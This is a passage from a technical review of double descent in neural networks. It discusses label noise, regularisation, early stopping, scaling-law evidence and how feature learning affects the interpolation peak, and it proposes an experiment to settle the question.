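They tested this on networks trained with 10% or 20% of the labels replaced by random ones. For each mislabelled image, they found its nearest correctly labelled neighbours in the last hidden layer and checked whether most belonged to the image's true class. In two-layer MNIST networks, this was true for about 70% of the mislabelled images around the peak and for nearly all of them in wide networks. In convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, the share rose to about 60%, fell before the threshold and then recovered as the test error fell again.

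The ResNet18 results contradicted the hypothesis. The share fell to zero at the threshold and stayed there, because the neighbours of a mislabelled image now belonged to the class of its wrong label. The test error still showed a second descent, so a second descent does not require mislabelled images to be isolated in the hidden layer.

The MNIST result also lacks a comparison with a frozen hidden layer. Random features tend to keep similar images close together, so a wide random layer might pass the same test without having learned anything.

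Umar, Nando Tezoh and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations*, give some reason for this worry. They compared hidden layers using a measure called information imbalance. It is calculated by finding each image's nearest neighbour in layer A, then ranking that neighbour by its distance from the image in layer B. If the average rank is 100 among 2,000 images, the imbalance is 2 × 100/2,000 = 0.1. A value near 0 means that A predicts B's neighbourhoods, and a value near 1 means that it does not.

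In wide networks trained on correctly labelled MNIST images, the hidden layer and a random layer predicted each other equally well, and increasingly well as the network and dataset grew together. The far end of the second descent in these shallow networks may therefore provide little evidence about learned features. However, training on entirely random labels did change the hidden layer, and a classifier fitted on it predicted the true labels less accurately than one fitted on random features.

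Umar and colleagues trained ten networks of each width on the same data from different random starts and compared their hidden layers. With noisy labels, the hidden layers became more similar as the width first grew, less similar as the test error rose, and more similar again beyond the peak. The same happened in convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. Two random layers would only become more similar as they widened, so the drop in similarity must come from training. The instability near the threshold therefore affects the learned features as well as the weights on them.

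Far beyond the peak, hidden layers trained on noisy labels became almost equivalent to those trained on clean ones. The remaining damage was in the last step, which maps the hidden layer to the ten class scores. So in wide networks, label noise mainly hurts the weights fitted to the features, which is also where it acts in a fixed-feature model.

### Between storing examples and storing features

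In a small model from the AI company Anthropic, it is possible to see what the hidden layer stores on each side of a peak. Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023), in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, trained a network to compress a list of 10,000 numbers into two and then reconstruct the list:

output = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Here x is the input, W is a two-row table of trained weights, and b is a list of 10,000 trained constants. Each entry of x is zero with probability 0.999, so a typical input has about ten nonzero entries. Henighan and colleagues call the 10,000 entries features because they stand for properties that a real network might represent. In the sense used in the rest of this report, the features are the two numbers that W compresses x into.

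With few training examples, the network memorised them and placed them at equal angles around a circle in its two-dimensional hidden layer. Its weights for individual entries formed no clear pattern. With 5,000 or more examples, it gave five of the entries their own directions, arranged as a pentagon, and largely ignored the rest. Test loss had a local peak between these two regimes, where the hidden layer showed neither pattern clearly.

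There was no label noise, since the target was the input itself. Henighan and colleagues attribute the bump to the error that remains because two numbers cannot encode 10,000. Here again, the part of the task that the model cannot learn acts like noise.

The main plots vary the amount of data, so they show sample-wise double descent. When the researchers also varied the number of hidden dimensions, they found regions where a larger network did worse. Weaker weight decay made the effect stronger, as in other double descent experiments.

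Two outside researchers repeated the work. Marius Hobbhahn found the same pattern with a tenth as many entries, and also with other loss functions. Adam Jermyn found the same regimes at different dataset sizes. His networks left the memorising regime at about 100 examples instead of 700 and reached the pentagon stage at about 20,000 instead of 5,000. Between those points, his test loss rose as high as 5,000, compared with about 1.01 in the original. He could not find the cause, so the size of the bump is not reliable.

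Jermyn also tested what determines where the transition ends. Changing how often entries were nonzero moved the end, but changing the weight decay did not. The networks began to represent entries once each had appeared in about ten training examples, so the end depends on a property of the data, and a simple count of weights would not predict it. The network has 30,000 parameters and must reproduce 10,000 outputs per example, so counting equations would put the threshold at three examples. It can memorise hundreds because most of the targets are zero, and the ReLU outputs zero for any negative input.

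The toy model clearly shows a peak in a network whose hidden layer changes with the data. The peak occurs where the hidden layer goes from storing examples to storing entries. Henighan and colleagues did not run the same task with W frozen, so it is unclear whether this change causes the peak or whether both happen because the network runs out of room to memorise.

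## The view that ordinary training hides the peak

Most of the peaks that *Deep Double Descent* reports come from long training runs without a penalty on large weights, often on deliberately corrupted labels. Practitioners usually penalise large weights, stop when the error on held-out data stops improving, and try to clean their data. Jeffares and van der Schaar argue that nobody should expect a peak under such training. They class double descent as an "edge case", a result that challenges intuition but rarely matters in applications. They suggest that ordinary training, including the regularising effect of stochastic gradient descent, may explain why scaling studies of language and vision models generally find no peak. They ran no new experiments on this point, so their argument depends on how each of these practices works and on what the scaling studies measured.

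### How a ridge penalty limits the damage

Least squares multiplies the labels' component along each direction by 1/s, where s is a singular value. A ridge penalty, which adds λ times the squared length of the weight vector to the squared error, changes this multiplier to

s/(s² + λ)

For large s the two are almost equal, but the penalised multiplier never exceeds 1/(2√λ), however small s is.

The earlier example with feature values (1, 1) and (1, 1.1) has singular values of about 2.05 and 0.049. Without a penalty, the fit multiplies noise in the weak direction by 20.5. A penalty of λ = 0.01 reduces that multiplier to 3.9 and barely changes the multiplier for the strong direction, from 0.488 to 0.486. With the penalty, raising the second label from 2 to 2.1 moves the weights by 0.27 instead of 1.41, and the prediction for the input (1, −1) by 0.39 instead of 2.

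The penalty also introduces bias. With the original labels, the penalised model predicts 0.34 for that input, whereas the exact fit predicts 2. If the exact fit were correct, the penalty would have made the prediction more stable but wrong.

The right penalty makes this exchange worthwhile. Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, studied linear regression on d independent normal inputs of equal variance, with noise variance σ² and true weights of length r. The best penalty is λ = dσ²/r², whatever the number of examples, and the expected test error is then

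σ² + the average of [σ²/(s₁² + λ) + … + σ²/(s_d² + λ)]

where sᵢ is zero for any direction that the training inputs do not cover. An extra example cannot lower any singular value, so it cannot raise any term of the sum. More data therefore never hurts the best-penalised model. No term can exceed r²/d either, so the model never does worse than one that always predicts zero.

The table uses an example from their paper, with 500 inputs, r = 1 and σ = 0.5, so the best λ is 125. The errors come from the standard formulas for large d and include the noise in new labels.

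| Examples | Test error, no penalty | Test error, best penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| 450 | 2.65 | 0.68 |
| 500 | infinite | 0.64 |
| 550 | 2.80 | 0.60 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.43 |

Nakkiran and colleagues proved a matching result for model size. They kept the data fixed, projected the inputs onto a growing number of random directions, and showed that with the best penalty at each size, a larger model was never worse than a smaller one. In experiments, random-feature classifiers and convolutional networks with tuned penalties also improved steadily. The guarantee does not cover all data, however. For one artificial dataset, with non-normal inputs and noise that varied from input to input, extra examples could raise the error even with the best ridge penalty.

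### Stopping early

Gradient descent from zero fits the directions with large singular values first. After t steps of size η, its multiplier for a direction with singular value s is (1 − (1 − ηs²)ᵗ)/s, which takes many steps to approach 1/s when s is small. *Multi-Scale Feature Learning Dynamics* (Pezeshki, Mitra and colleagues, 2021) showed that stopping a linear model after t steps acts approximately like adding a ridge penalty of 1/(ηt).

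In the two-example problem, training for 1,000 steps of size 0.1 corresponds to a ridge penalty of 0.01. This training multiplies noise in the weak direction by 4.3, close to the 3.9 under the ridge penalty. After 10,000 steps the multiplier is 18.6, so most of the protection against noise is gone. Training for thousands of epochs without a penalty therefore removes the protection that a shorter run provides by accident.

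Stopping training early and penalizing large weights match only loosely outside special cases. In *Regularization-wise double descent*, Yilmaz and Heckel (2022) proved that the two methods have equal test error in a linear model with many more examples than features, but only if each weight has its own suitably chosen penalty. They also trained a two-layer ReLU network on noisy data. Its test error fell, rose and fell again as they weakened the penalty, but did not follow this pattern over the course of training without a penalty.

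### Why test error can fall twice during training

Early stopping is harder to apply when test error rises and then falls again, as it does in epoch-wise double descent. *Deep Double Descent* attributed this pattern to the network crossing the interpolation threshold partway through training. Heckel and Yilmaz (2020), in *Early Stopping in Deep Networks*, proposed instead that parts of a model learn at different speeds, each with its own U-shaped error curve, and that the sum of these curves can fall twice.

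They showed this for linear regression with many more examples than features. For a feature with variance q and true weight θ, the contribution to the test error after t steps is approximately

qθ²(1 − ηq)²ᵗ + (σ²/n)(1 − (1 − ηq)ᵗ)²

The first term is the signal the model has not yet learned, and the second is the noise it has already fitted. In the paper's example, one feature has variance 1 and weight 1.5, and the other has variance 0.0225 and weight 10. Both carry a signal of 2.25, but at a step size of 0.05 the model learns the second feature about 44 times more slowly.

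Suppose σ²/n is 2. The summed error starts at 4.5 and drops to 3.23 by step 16, when the model has learned much of the fast feature. It climbs to 3.83 by about step 75 as the fast feature's weight fits noise. It then falls to 3.06 by about step 670, as the model learns the slow feature, and rises towards 4 after that. If the slow feature's step size is 44 times larger, the two features' errors reach their minima at the same time. The summed error then falls only once, to 2.12 by about step 15, which is lower than either earlier minimum.

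Heckel and Yilmaz applied the same remedy to networks trained on CIFAR-10 with 20% random labels. In a five-layer convolutional network, the last layer learned faster than the earlier layers. A smaller step size for the last layer removed the double descent and lowered the best test error. For a ResNet-18, reducing the step size in the later half of the layers was enough. They also found that the convolutional network's variance rose throughout training, whereas in model-wise double descent it rises and then falls.

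Epoch-wise double descent therefore doesn't have to involve the interpolation threshold, and it can occur in models with fewer weights than examples. It also doesn't depend on learned features, since the linear example has fixed features and the proof for two-layer networks assumes a width so large that training is lazy.

Weight decay can hide double descent when a model learns features at different speeds. Pezeshki and colleagues trained ResNet-18s on data with 15% corrupted labels, using different amounts of weight decay, and compared them with a linear model that learns some features 100 times faster than others. Neither overfitted with strong weight decay, while intermediate amounts gave a single U-shaped error curve and weak weight decay gave double descent. In the linear model, the intermediate penalty also kept the slow features from being learned, so hiding the second descent can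 mean losing the improvement it would have brought.

### When a feature-learning network starts to overfit

In *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, Montanari and Urbani (2025) worked out how long a network can train before it overfits. They trained both layers of a two-layer network by gradient flow, under the mean-field scaling that Ba and colleagues left out of their analysis. The labels depended on a single direction in the input space, plus noise. In the main example, the network had about 3.3 first-layer weights per training example and could fit the noisy labels exactly.

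When the starting weights are small and the network is wide, training has three stages:

| Training time | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| around 1 | falls | falls with it, as the network finds the direction |
| between 1 and m | falls slowly | stays roughly constant |
| around m and later | falls to zero | rises to that of a fixed-feature method |

In the last stage the network loses the direction it had found, which Montanari and Urbani call "feature unlearning".

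The training time before a network starts to overfit is proportional to its width. In these units, a network with 1,000 neurons can train about ten times longer than one with 100 before its training and test errors separate. Stopping during that interval preserves the learned features and avoids most of the overfitting. A network stopped then has not fitted its training labels exactly, so there is no reason to expect test error to peak at the network size where exact fitting first becomes possible.

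The result also makes it harder to interpret experiments that train every network to zero training error. By then, a network of this kind predicts no better than a fixed-feature method, so its test error is a poor guide to the features it had learned earlier. However, Montanari and Urbani did not look for a peak in test error as width varies. Their calculation also replaces the network's errors with normally distributed random functions of the same mean and covariance, an approximation that matched the behaviour of actual networks well.

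### What the scaling studies measured

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's loss on new data from its size and the amount of training data. The curves in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) show early-stopped test loss, which varies smoothly with both quantities. Hoffmann and colleagues refined these results in 2022 into the Chinchilla law:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of weights, and D is the number of training tokens (words or pieces of words). The other symbols are positive constants fitted to the results. With D fixed, the predicted loss always falls as N grows.

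This smooth curve is weak evidence that regularisation hides a peak, because the models were far from exact fit. The law assumes that a model sees each token once, and training uses computing power most efficiently at about 20 tokens per weight. A model trained this way cannot memorise its text by repetition, whatever its regularisation penalty.

Smooth scaling laws can also coexist with a peak. *Asymmetric Scaling Laws from Sparse Features* (2026) analyses a random-feature model whose loss follows one power law when data are scarce and another when weights are scarce. Without a ridge penalty, a sharp peak separates the two regimes. Researchers who sampled only one side of the peak would see a smooth decline.

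A stricter check is to train larger and larger models on many passes over a small dataset. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, did this with 200 million tokens of web text. With the usual weight decay of 0.1, and the learning rate and number of passes tuned for each size, a model with 1.4 billion weights did worse than one with 600 million. They note that the 2020 study also found that loss rose with model size when the dataset was fixed.

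They then tuned the weight decay as well. The loss fell steadily as size increased, roughly following 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02, where N is the size in billions. The last column shows the values from this formula.

| Weights | Weights per token | Best weight decay | Passes over the data | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.75 | 0.8 | 16 | 3.78 |
| 300 million | 1.5 | 1.6 | 16 | 3.60 |
| 600 million | 3 | 3.2 | 8 | 3.51 |
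| 1.4 billion | 7 | 3.2 | 8 | 3.47 |

When Kim and colleagues trained models of every size with the weight decay that was best for the smallest, the loss no longer fell steadily. This agrees with the ridge theorem, which also requires a penalty tuned for each problem. The results count against the idea that ordinary settings are enough to hide the peak, since the largest model needed about 30 times the usual weight decay.

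The rise under the usual setting may not be an interpolation peak. Nobody trained a model beyond 1.4 billion weights in this experiment, so a second descent had no chance to appear. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, covered more ground with hundreds of models of 15 million to a billion weights, trained for up to 16 passes on 50 million to 6 billion tokens. They added one term to the Chinchilla law:

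P × R × N/U

Here U is the number of distinct tokens, R the number of passes after the first, and P a fitted constant. With one pass, R is zero and the formula reduces to the original law. With several passes, the predicted loss falls as N grows, then rises, and does not fall again. A version with more fitted constants matched the results almost perfectly, so a second descent is unlikely within the tested range. Raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 cut P by about 70%.

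Language models can show a peak along a different axis, the number of times that some of the training data is repeated. Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, trained models of 34 to 344 million weights. In each run, 90% of the tokens were fresh text and 10% came from a small pool of documents repeated R times. They varied R without changing the total amount of training. The loss on new text was highest at an intermediate R, typically about 3% above that of a run with no repetition. For the largest model, the worst R wasted about a third of the computing power.

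Chudnovsky and colleagues reproduced the pattern in linear regression with duplicated examples and some relevant inputs missing, so it does not depend on anything specific to language models. But a simple count of weights doesn't explain it. The worst pool had about 50,000 tokens for the smallest model and 4.5 million for the largest, or roughly 680 and 76 weights per repeated token, respectively.

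Very long training can also expose a model-wise peak. *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports experiments on networks that generate data by removing noise step by step. After two million training steps, test loss peaked at a certain number of weights, and that number grew in proportion to the size of the training set.

Theory gives little guidance on how language models will behave in this regime. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of the field, lists open problems that include how error changes with the number of passes over the training data and whether a language model can fit its training text exactly without harm.

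### Averaging over many plausible networks

Cheng and Spiegel kept the same data and architecture but changed how they got predictions from training. For each width of the convolutional network in which they had found a peak, they approximated a Bayesian average. This method starts with a probability distribution over the weights, in this case a normal distribution, updates it with the training data, and averages the predictions of all the networks that remain plausible.

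They sampled these networks by adding random noise to each gradient step, along with a pull towards the weights that the starting distribution favours. For each width, they averaged the predictions of ten snapshots from each of eight such runs. With 20% random labels, the cross-entropy of this average had no pronounced peak, whereas that of the ordinary networks did.

The contrast was larger when every training label was random. The best possible prediction is then a probability of 0.1 for each of the ten classes, which gives a cross-entropy of 2.303. Near the threshold, the average of many networks reached this value, while ordinary networks had a mean cross-entropy of 8.659, equivalent to giving the correct label a probability of about 0.0002. A network that can only just fit random labels makes confident predictions with no basis, and averaging many such networks cancels the confidence.

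Doubling the number of steps or halving their size changed the average's loss by less than 0.02. Cheng and Spiegel acknowledge that this does not prove their sampling had converged. The method also adds a penalty-like pull, noise and averaging together, so the comparison does not show how much each contributes. The method differs from ordinary training too, since most users deploy a single network. Still, the comparison shows that a peak can depend on the prediction rule at a fixed width, and not only on the width.

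### Penalties that produce a rise

Weight decay usually removes double descent, but it can also produce it. Yilmaz and Heckel found that test error fell, rose and fell again as they weakened weight decay in a five-layer convolutional network and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with noisy labels, and also on CIFAR-100 with clean labels. In linear models, the cause is the same as for double descent over training time. Different features need different penalties, so as a single λ varies, each feature's contribution to the error follows a U-shaped curve with its minimum at a different λ. In a two-layer network, a larger penalty on the second layer removed the rise and lowered the best error. That network was outside the lazy regime, so the explanation from linear models applies to it only by analogy.

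Yu (2025), in *The Mathematical Theory of Double Descent as Shrinkage not Overfitting*, proves that a penalty on the path norm can make test error fall, rise to a peak, and fall again as width grows. To compute the path norm, one multiplies the absolute weights along each route from an input to the output and adds up the products. The proof prescribes the penalty's strength at each width, and the peak occurs at a threshold set by network size and sample size.

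The penalty is strong enough to suppress the noise at every width, so overfitting does not contribute to this rise. Below the threshold, the proof requires a stronger penalty for wider networks, and the stronger penalty pulls their predictions further from the target. Past the threshold, a different bound permits a weaker penalty. Yu also proves that no penalty that stays the same at every width can both satisfy the requirement near the threshold and reach the low error of very wide networks.

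These results concern a penalty chosen to meet the conditions of a proof. A practitioner who tunes the penalty on held-out data may not follow the same schedule, so the rise may not appear in practice. Yu does not claim that the mechanism explains peaks in networks trained without a penalty.

### The same treatments on fixed features

Every treatment that flattens the curve for a network also flattens it for a fixed-feature model. The ridge theorem and the formula for early stopping are results about linear regression. In that setting, Bayesian averaging with a normal prior over the weights gives exactly a ridge prediction. If each weight's prior variance is r²/d, the ridge penalty is dσ²/r², which Nakkiran and colleagues found to be the best.

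Ordinary training can explain why practitioners rarely see a peak in test error, but not why models with fixed features and models that learn their features would differ if they were trained the same way. Part of the apparent difference may arise because researchers have compared unpenalised least squares to networks trained with weight decay and early stopping.

Some results do not fit this explanation. Early stopping did not remove the peak for ResNet18s on clean CIFAR-100. Some networks had no peak even without regularisation, including the ResNet18s on clean CIFAR-10, which showed only a plateau, and the networks whose first layer Ba and colleagues trained, which may all have been past the threshold.

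Clean labels are one reason for the plateau, but random-feature models peak even with clean labels because the part of the target they cannot learn acts like noise. A network that learns suitable features may leave less of the target unlearned, and so have less of this noise to amplify. If so, feature learning would shrink the peak even with the same penalty and training time for both kinds of model.

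## Does the peak shrink when only the amount of feature learning changes?

Some researchers credit feature learning for the missing peak, and others credit ordinary training. To test these explanations, an experimenter could keep the data, architecture and stopping rule fixed, change only how far the features move during training, and compare the heights of the peaks. None of the studies below does quite this. The closest found a peak whether the features moved a little or a lot. Others found that feature learning reduces the kind of error that makes up most of the peak, but they did not measure the peak itself.

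### One number that sets how far the features move

Multiplying a network's output by a large factor α makes its training lazy. Researchers who use α as a control usually train the model

F(x) = α × (f(x; w) − f(x; w₀))

where w₀ stands for the starting weights. Subtracting the starting output makes F zero before training at every α. Otherwise a large α would also magnify the random output of the untrained network.

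A network with two weights shows the effect. Let f = a × w × x, where w × x is the feature and a and w both start at 1. The only training example has x = 1 and label 2. To fit the label, a × w must reach 1 + 2/α, and gradient flow keeps a and w equal because they start equal. The feature starts at 1 and ends at 1.01 with α = 100, 1.73 with α = 1, and 4.58 with α = 0.1. All three networks fit the label exactly.

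Width also affects how far each neuron must move. Suppose the output adds up the contributions of h neurons, each multiplied by 1/√h, a common choice. If every neuron shifts by δ in a helpful direction, F changes by about α√h × δ. Changing F by 1 then takes a shift of about 1/(α√h) per neuron, which is 0.1 for 100 neurons at α = 1 and 0.01 for 10,000. Geiger, Spigler and colleagues (2020) confirmed this scaling for networks with three hidden layers in *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks*. They varied α over eleven orders of magnitude on 10,000 small pictures of clothes, and the change from lazy training to feature learning always came at about the same value of α√h.

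An ordinary sweep over width at a fixed α therefore also makes the wider networks lazier. To avoid this, one can hold α√h constant, or scale the starting weights and step sizes so that features keep changing at any width. *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* (2023) reports that networks scaled the second way behave consistently across widths, while networks with the usual lazy scaling do not.

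Experimenters also need to check that the features changed. They commonly measure how much training changes the tangent kernel, a table with one entry for each pair of inputs. Each entry is the dot product of the output's gradients with respect to the weights at those two inputs. Lazy training leaves this table almost unchanged. The distance the weights travel is a less reliable measure. Montanari and Urbani analysed two-layer networks with large second-layer weights and found a stage in which the first-layer weights moved far, but at right angles to the one direction that determined the labels. During this stage, training error fell but test error did not change.

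### A peak at every output scale

The best direct comparison comes from the review of jamming by Geiger, Petrini and Wyart. They used gradient flow to train fully connected networks with two hidden layers towards zero loss on 5,000 images, either MNIST digits sorted into odd and even or CIFAR-10 photographs sorted into two groups. For each value of α√h, they varied the width. They drew the border between the lazy and feature-learning regimes where the change in the tangent kernel during training was as large as the initial kernel.

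First they used principal components to reduce each digit to 10 numbers and each photograph to 30. They did this because with all 784 pixels as inputs, a network of this kind has about 5,000 weights at a width of six, so the threshold would fall at a handful of neurons. With 10 inputs, a network reaches 5,000 weights at a width of about 65, which allows a detailed sweep of widths.

Test error peaked at all three plotted values of the scale α√h, but the threshold, meaning the number of weights needed to fit the data, changed with the scale. Networks needed fewer weights at the scales where their averaged predictions were most accurate, as one would expect if those scales made the task easier. The measured threshold also depended on how long training ran, since training slows down near the threshold.

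This comparison keeps the data, architecture, loss and training method the same, but it only partly answers the question, because the paper reports a peak at every scale without measuring how its height changes. The labels had no added noise. Feature learning was also unlikely to help in this set-up. Geiger, Spigler and colleagues found that fully connected networks usually predicted images better when training was lazy, whereas convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 did better when they learned features. If learned features flatten the peak by suiting the task better, the effect would be hard to see in fully connected networks trained on images.

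In both regimes, the peak vanished when Geiger, Petrini and Wyart averaged 20 networks that differed only in their starting weights. Averaging mainly reduces the variance caused by different starting weights, so almost all of the peak must have come from that variance, as in a random-feature model with clean labels. Anything that makes networks with different starting weights agree more closely should therefore shrink the peak.

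### Networks that agree more when they learn features

Atanasov, Bordelon and colleagues (2022), in *The Onset of Variance-Limited Behavior for Networks*, measured how feature learning affects this disagreement. They trained fully connected ReLU networks with up to 1,000 neurons per layer to learn a polynomial of the input's position along one direction, using labels without noise. They trained on squared error with full-batch gradient descent and used the output scale to control feature learning. For each setting they trained 400 networks, combining 20 training sets with 20 sets of starting weights.

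With few examples, a wide network predicts about as well as an infinitely wide one. Beyond a certain number of examples it falls behind, because its error includes variance between starts that an infinitely wide network does not have. Atanasov and colleagues put this point where averaging over starts halves the error. For their task it grew with the square root of the width, and a rough calculation shows why. The error of an infinitely wide lazy network falls as C/n² with n examples, and the variance between starts is about V/h at width h, for some constants C and V. The two are equal when

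n = √(C × h/V)

Four times the width doubles this number. So does cutting V to a quarter.

Feature learning delayed the point at which finite networks fell behind the infinitely wide lazy network. At every training-set size, averaging removed a smaller share of the error from networks with a small output scale than from lazy ones. For a range of training-set sizes, the feature-learning networks could even beat the infinitely wide lazy network, although they too fell behind it with enough data. Atanasov and colleagues' explanation is that training pulls the tangent kernel towards a pattern set by the labels. That pattern is the same whatever the starting weights, so as it makes up more of the kernel, the random part matters less. They also found that regression with the final kernel, whose features are fixed but already shaped by the labels, reproduced the trained network's test error.

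*Dynamics of Finite Width Kernel and Prediction Fluctuations* (2023) supports the same mechanism by calculating the leading random fluctuations of wide networks that learn features. It finds that feature learning can reduce these fluctuations and so bring a finite network closer to the infinitely wide limit. The method expands around infinite width, so it is least reliable in the narrow networks where the threshold usually lies. The computation required also grows with the fourth power of both the number of examples and the number of training steps, which rules out exact calculations for deep networks on large datasets.

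Neither result measures the peak. Atanasov and colleagues varied the amount of data and the output scale, but did not sweep width through the interpolation threshold. In additional runs with wide ResNets on CIFAR, feature-learning networks again beat lazy ones and gained less from averaging, which suggests that the effect on variance is not limited to polynomials.

### A smaller peak in an attention model

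*In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (Gu, Xu and Zdeborová, 2026) compared the two kinds of model on a task closer to those of language models. It studied in-context learning, in which a trained model works out a new task from examples in its prompt without changing its weights. Each prompt contained 1,024 labelled inputs and one more input whose label the model had to predict. Each input was a list of 32 numbers. The labels in a prompt depended, through a curved function, on the inputs' position along one direction, which differed from task to task. The training prompts came from a pool of 24 tasks.

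Both models use a single layer of attention, which here scores how strongly each labelled example should count towards the prediction for the final input. The kernel learner expands the 32 input numbers into 559 fixed features, so its attention matrix has 559 × 559 = 312,481 weights. The feature learner applies attention to the raw inputs, so its matrix has 32 × 32 = 1,024 weights. It then passes the result through a trained curve, the readout.

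The number of training prompts ranged from 288 to 1.2 million. The feature learner's error peaked near 1,024 prompts and the kernel learner's near 312,481. Between the two peaks the feature learner did better, and the kernel learner caught up only on tasks from the training pool. The table gives the test errors at two training set sizes, scaled so that always predicting the average label gives an error of 1.

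| Training prompts | Tasks | Feature learner | Kernel learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36,864 | from the pool | 0.061 | 0.088 |
| 36,864 | new | 0.421 | 0.675 |
| 1,200,000 | from the pool | 0.046 | 0.037 |
| 1,200,000 | new | 0.354 | 0.657 |

These are sample-wise peaks, and their positions give little information about learned features. The feature learner trains in two stages. In the first, the readout is linear and fixed, so fitting the attention matrix is ordinary least squares on 1,024 fixed quantities, and the error peaks as usual at 1,024 examples. The kernel learner has the same kind of peak where the number of examples equals its number of weights, which is much larger. Both models were trained on the same tasks and prompts with the same penalty, but they differ 300-fold in size and apply the nonlinear step at different points.

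A cleaner comparison is between the feature learner before and after its second stage, in which Gu, Xu and Zdeborová froze the attention matrix and trained only the readout, using 1,024 fresh prompts. This shrank the peak substantially but did not remove it. Training the readout helps most where the error is large. Suppose the attention output equals the correct answer, with variance 1, plus an error with variance 9. Used directly, it has a squared error of 9. The best readout multiplies it by 0.1, which cuts the squared error to 0.9. When the error variance is only 0.1, the best readout reduces the squared error only from 0.1 to 0.091.

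The second stage can shrink unreliable predictions towards the average, much as a ridge penalty does, because it uses data that the first stage did not fit. Near the peak, the second stage used as many prompts as the first, although far fewer would be enough according to the paper. A network that trains all its layers on the same examples has no separate data for this, so the smaller peak here does not show that ordinary feature learning would have the same effect.

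### Freezing the first layer of very wide networks

Freezing a layer stops it from learning features. In an exact comparison of deep linear networks with frozen and trained hidden layers, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues found that training the hidden layers removed the model-wise peak. Kim, Sun and Liang (2026), in *Sublinearly Structured Deep Neural Networks Achieve Feature Learning Consistency for Compositional Functions*, compared frozen and trained layers in nonlinear networks with one hidden layer, using 4,000 MNIST images. With both layers trained, the second descent in test error ran from a width of about 50 to about 1,000. With the first layer fixed at random values and only the second trained, networks with widths from 4,000 to 8,000 reached zero training error but had very large test errors. Kim, Sun and Liang attribute these errors to features that are "purely noise".

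The design makes this result hard to interpret. Widths of 4,000 to 8,000 are about 80 to 160 times the threshold when both layers are trained, but only one to two times it when the first layer is frozen. The frozen networks were therefore close to the top of their own peak, and their errors are a poor guide to how well random features can predict digits.

Second, the second layer's weights also started at random values instead of zero. Gradient descent changes those weights only in directions that affect the training predictions. With 8,000 frozen features and 4,000 examples, the weights keep their random starting values in half of the directions, which adds noise to every prediction on new images. Sa-Couto and colleagues found that starting a random-feature fit away from zero could remove its second descent in the same way.

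The step size mattered as much as the design. When both layers were trained at a width of 5,000 with a step size of 0.001, the test loss was 0.523 after 4,000 passes through the data and still 0.497 after 100,000. With a step size of 0.01, it was 0.048 after 4,000 passes. Every run had zero training loss. Test error rose again at large widths with the smaller step size but not with the larger one. Kim, Sun and Liang judged from pictures of the first-layer features that the network had learned them properly with the larger step size but not with the smaller one.

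The same authors showed that width alone can strongly change the features a network learns. They generated labels with a small network that had 20 inputs and two hidden layers of five neurons, then measured how well trained networks recovered the most important direction in the small network's first layer. With 500 examples, a network of the right size recovered it with a correlation of 0.95 and had a test error of 0.05, while a network with two layers of 1,000 neurons had a correlation of 0.16 and a test error of 0.21. With 50,000 examples, the wide network's correlation rose to 0.88 and both test errors fell to 0.01. A sweep over width that does not control feature learning can therefore compare networks that have learned quite different features.

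### Less variance or fewer directions

These studies suggest that feature learning could shrink the peak by making networks from different random starts agree more, or by leaving the network with fewer directions to fit.

The evidence for lower variance is better, since averaging removes the peak and feature learning reduces the share of error that averaging can remove. But these findings come from different experiments, and Geiger, Petrini and Wyart's feature-learning networks still had a peak, so the reduction is not enough to remove it, at least for clean image labels. Training can also add variation near the threshold. Umar and colleagues found that, with noisy labels, the hidden layers of networks trained from different starting points became less alike as test error rose. Some of the error in narrow networks is also not variance, since *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across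 Widths At Realistic Scales* found that averaging many narrow networks does not reproduce the behaviour of a very wide one.

Label noise limits the mechanism further. Networks trained on the same wrong labels can make the same mistakes as a result, and greater agreement between random initializations does not remove them.

If the labels depend on only one or a few directions in the input, a network that found those directions would have a much smaller problem to solve and would leave less of the target to act as noise. But noise in the labels does not follow those directions, so a network that fits every noisy label exactly must use many others as well. In Montanari and Urbani's analysis, networks trained until they fitted noisy labels lost the direction they had found.

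Their results for different starting scales support the same conclusion. When the researchers held the second layer fixed, training error on pure noise reached zero only if that layer's weights exceeded a certain size. When they let the second layer train, its weights grew to about that size, whether they had started out small or moderately large. The starting scale mostly determined how long this growth took. If the same happens in deeper networks, training until they fit noisy labels exactly would remove much of the difference between the regimes and so make their peaks look alike.

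Theory also does not guarantee that learned features remove the peak. *Scaling Laws and Spectra of Shallow Neural Networks* (2025) analyses shallow networks in the feature-learning regime and still predicts an interpolation peak when the number of examples is close to the square of the input dimension and the weight penalty is weak.

### The experiment that would settle it

A decisive test would plot the height of the peak against the output scale. For each of several values of α√h, from clearly lazy to clearly feature-learning, an experimenter would hold α√h fixed and sweep the width from well below the threshold to well above it. A model with the same number of weights and its tangent kernel frozen at the start would serve as the fixed-feature end of the scale. Geiger, Spigler and colleagues found that the test error of very lazy networks matched that of such a model.

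The threshold moves with the scale, so it would have to be measured separately at each scale by counting how many examples the training procedure can fit. Comparing networks of equal width would confuse a shift of the peak with a change in its height. Feature learning can also raise or lower the whole curve, so the peak's height should be measured relative to the error of very wide networks at the same scale.

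Every network should train to the same small training loss rather than for the same number of steps, because training takes longest near the threshold and, for networks with small starting weights, takes longer as the width grows. The experimenter should record the test error during training, to show whether a peak appears only at exact fit, and should also vary the step size, which changed the test loss tenfold in Kim, Sun and Liang's wide networks.

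The experiment should use the same random label errors at every scale, alongside a run with clean labels. Training several networks from different initializations at each setting would show how much of the peak comes from variance between initializations. The experiment should include convolutional networks and transformers, because the controlled comparisons so far mostly use fully connected networks or a single attention layer, and because feature learning helps convolutional networks on images more than it helps fully connected ones.

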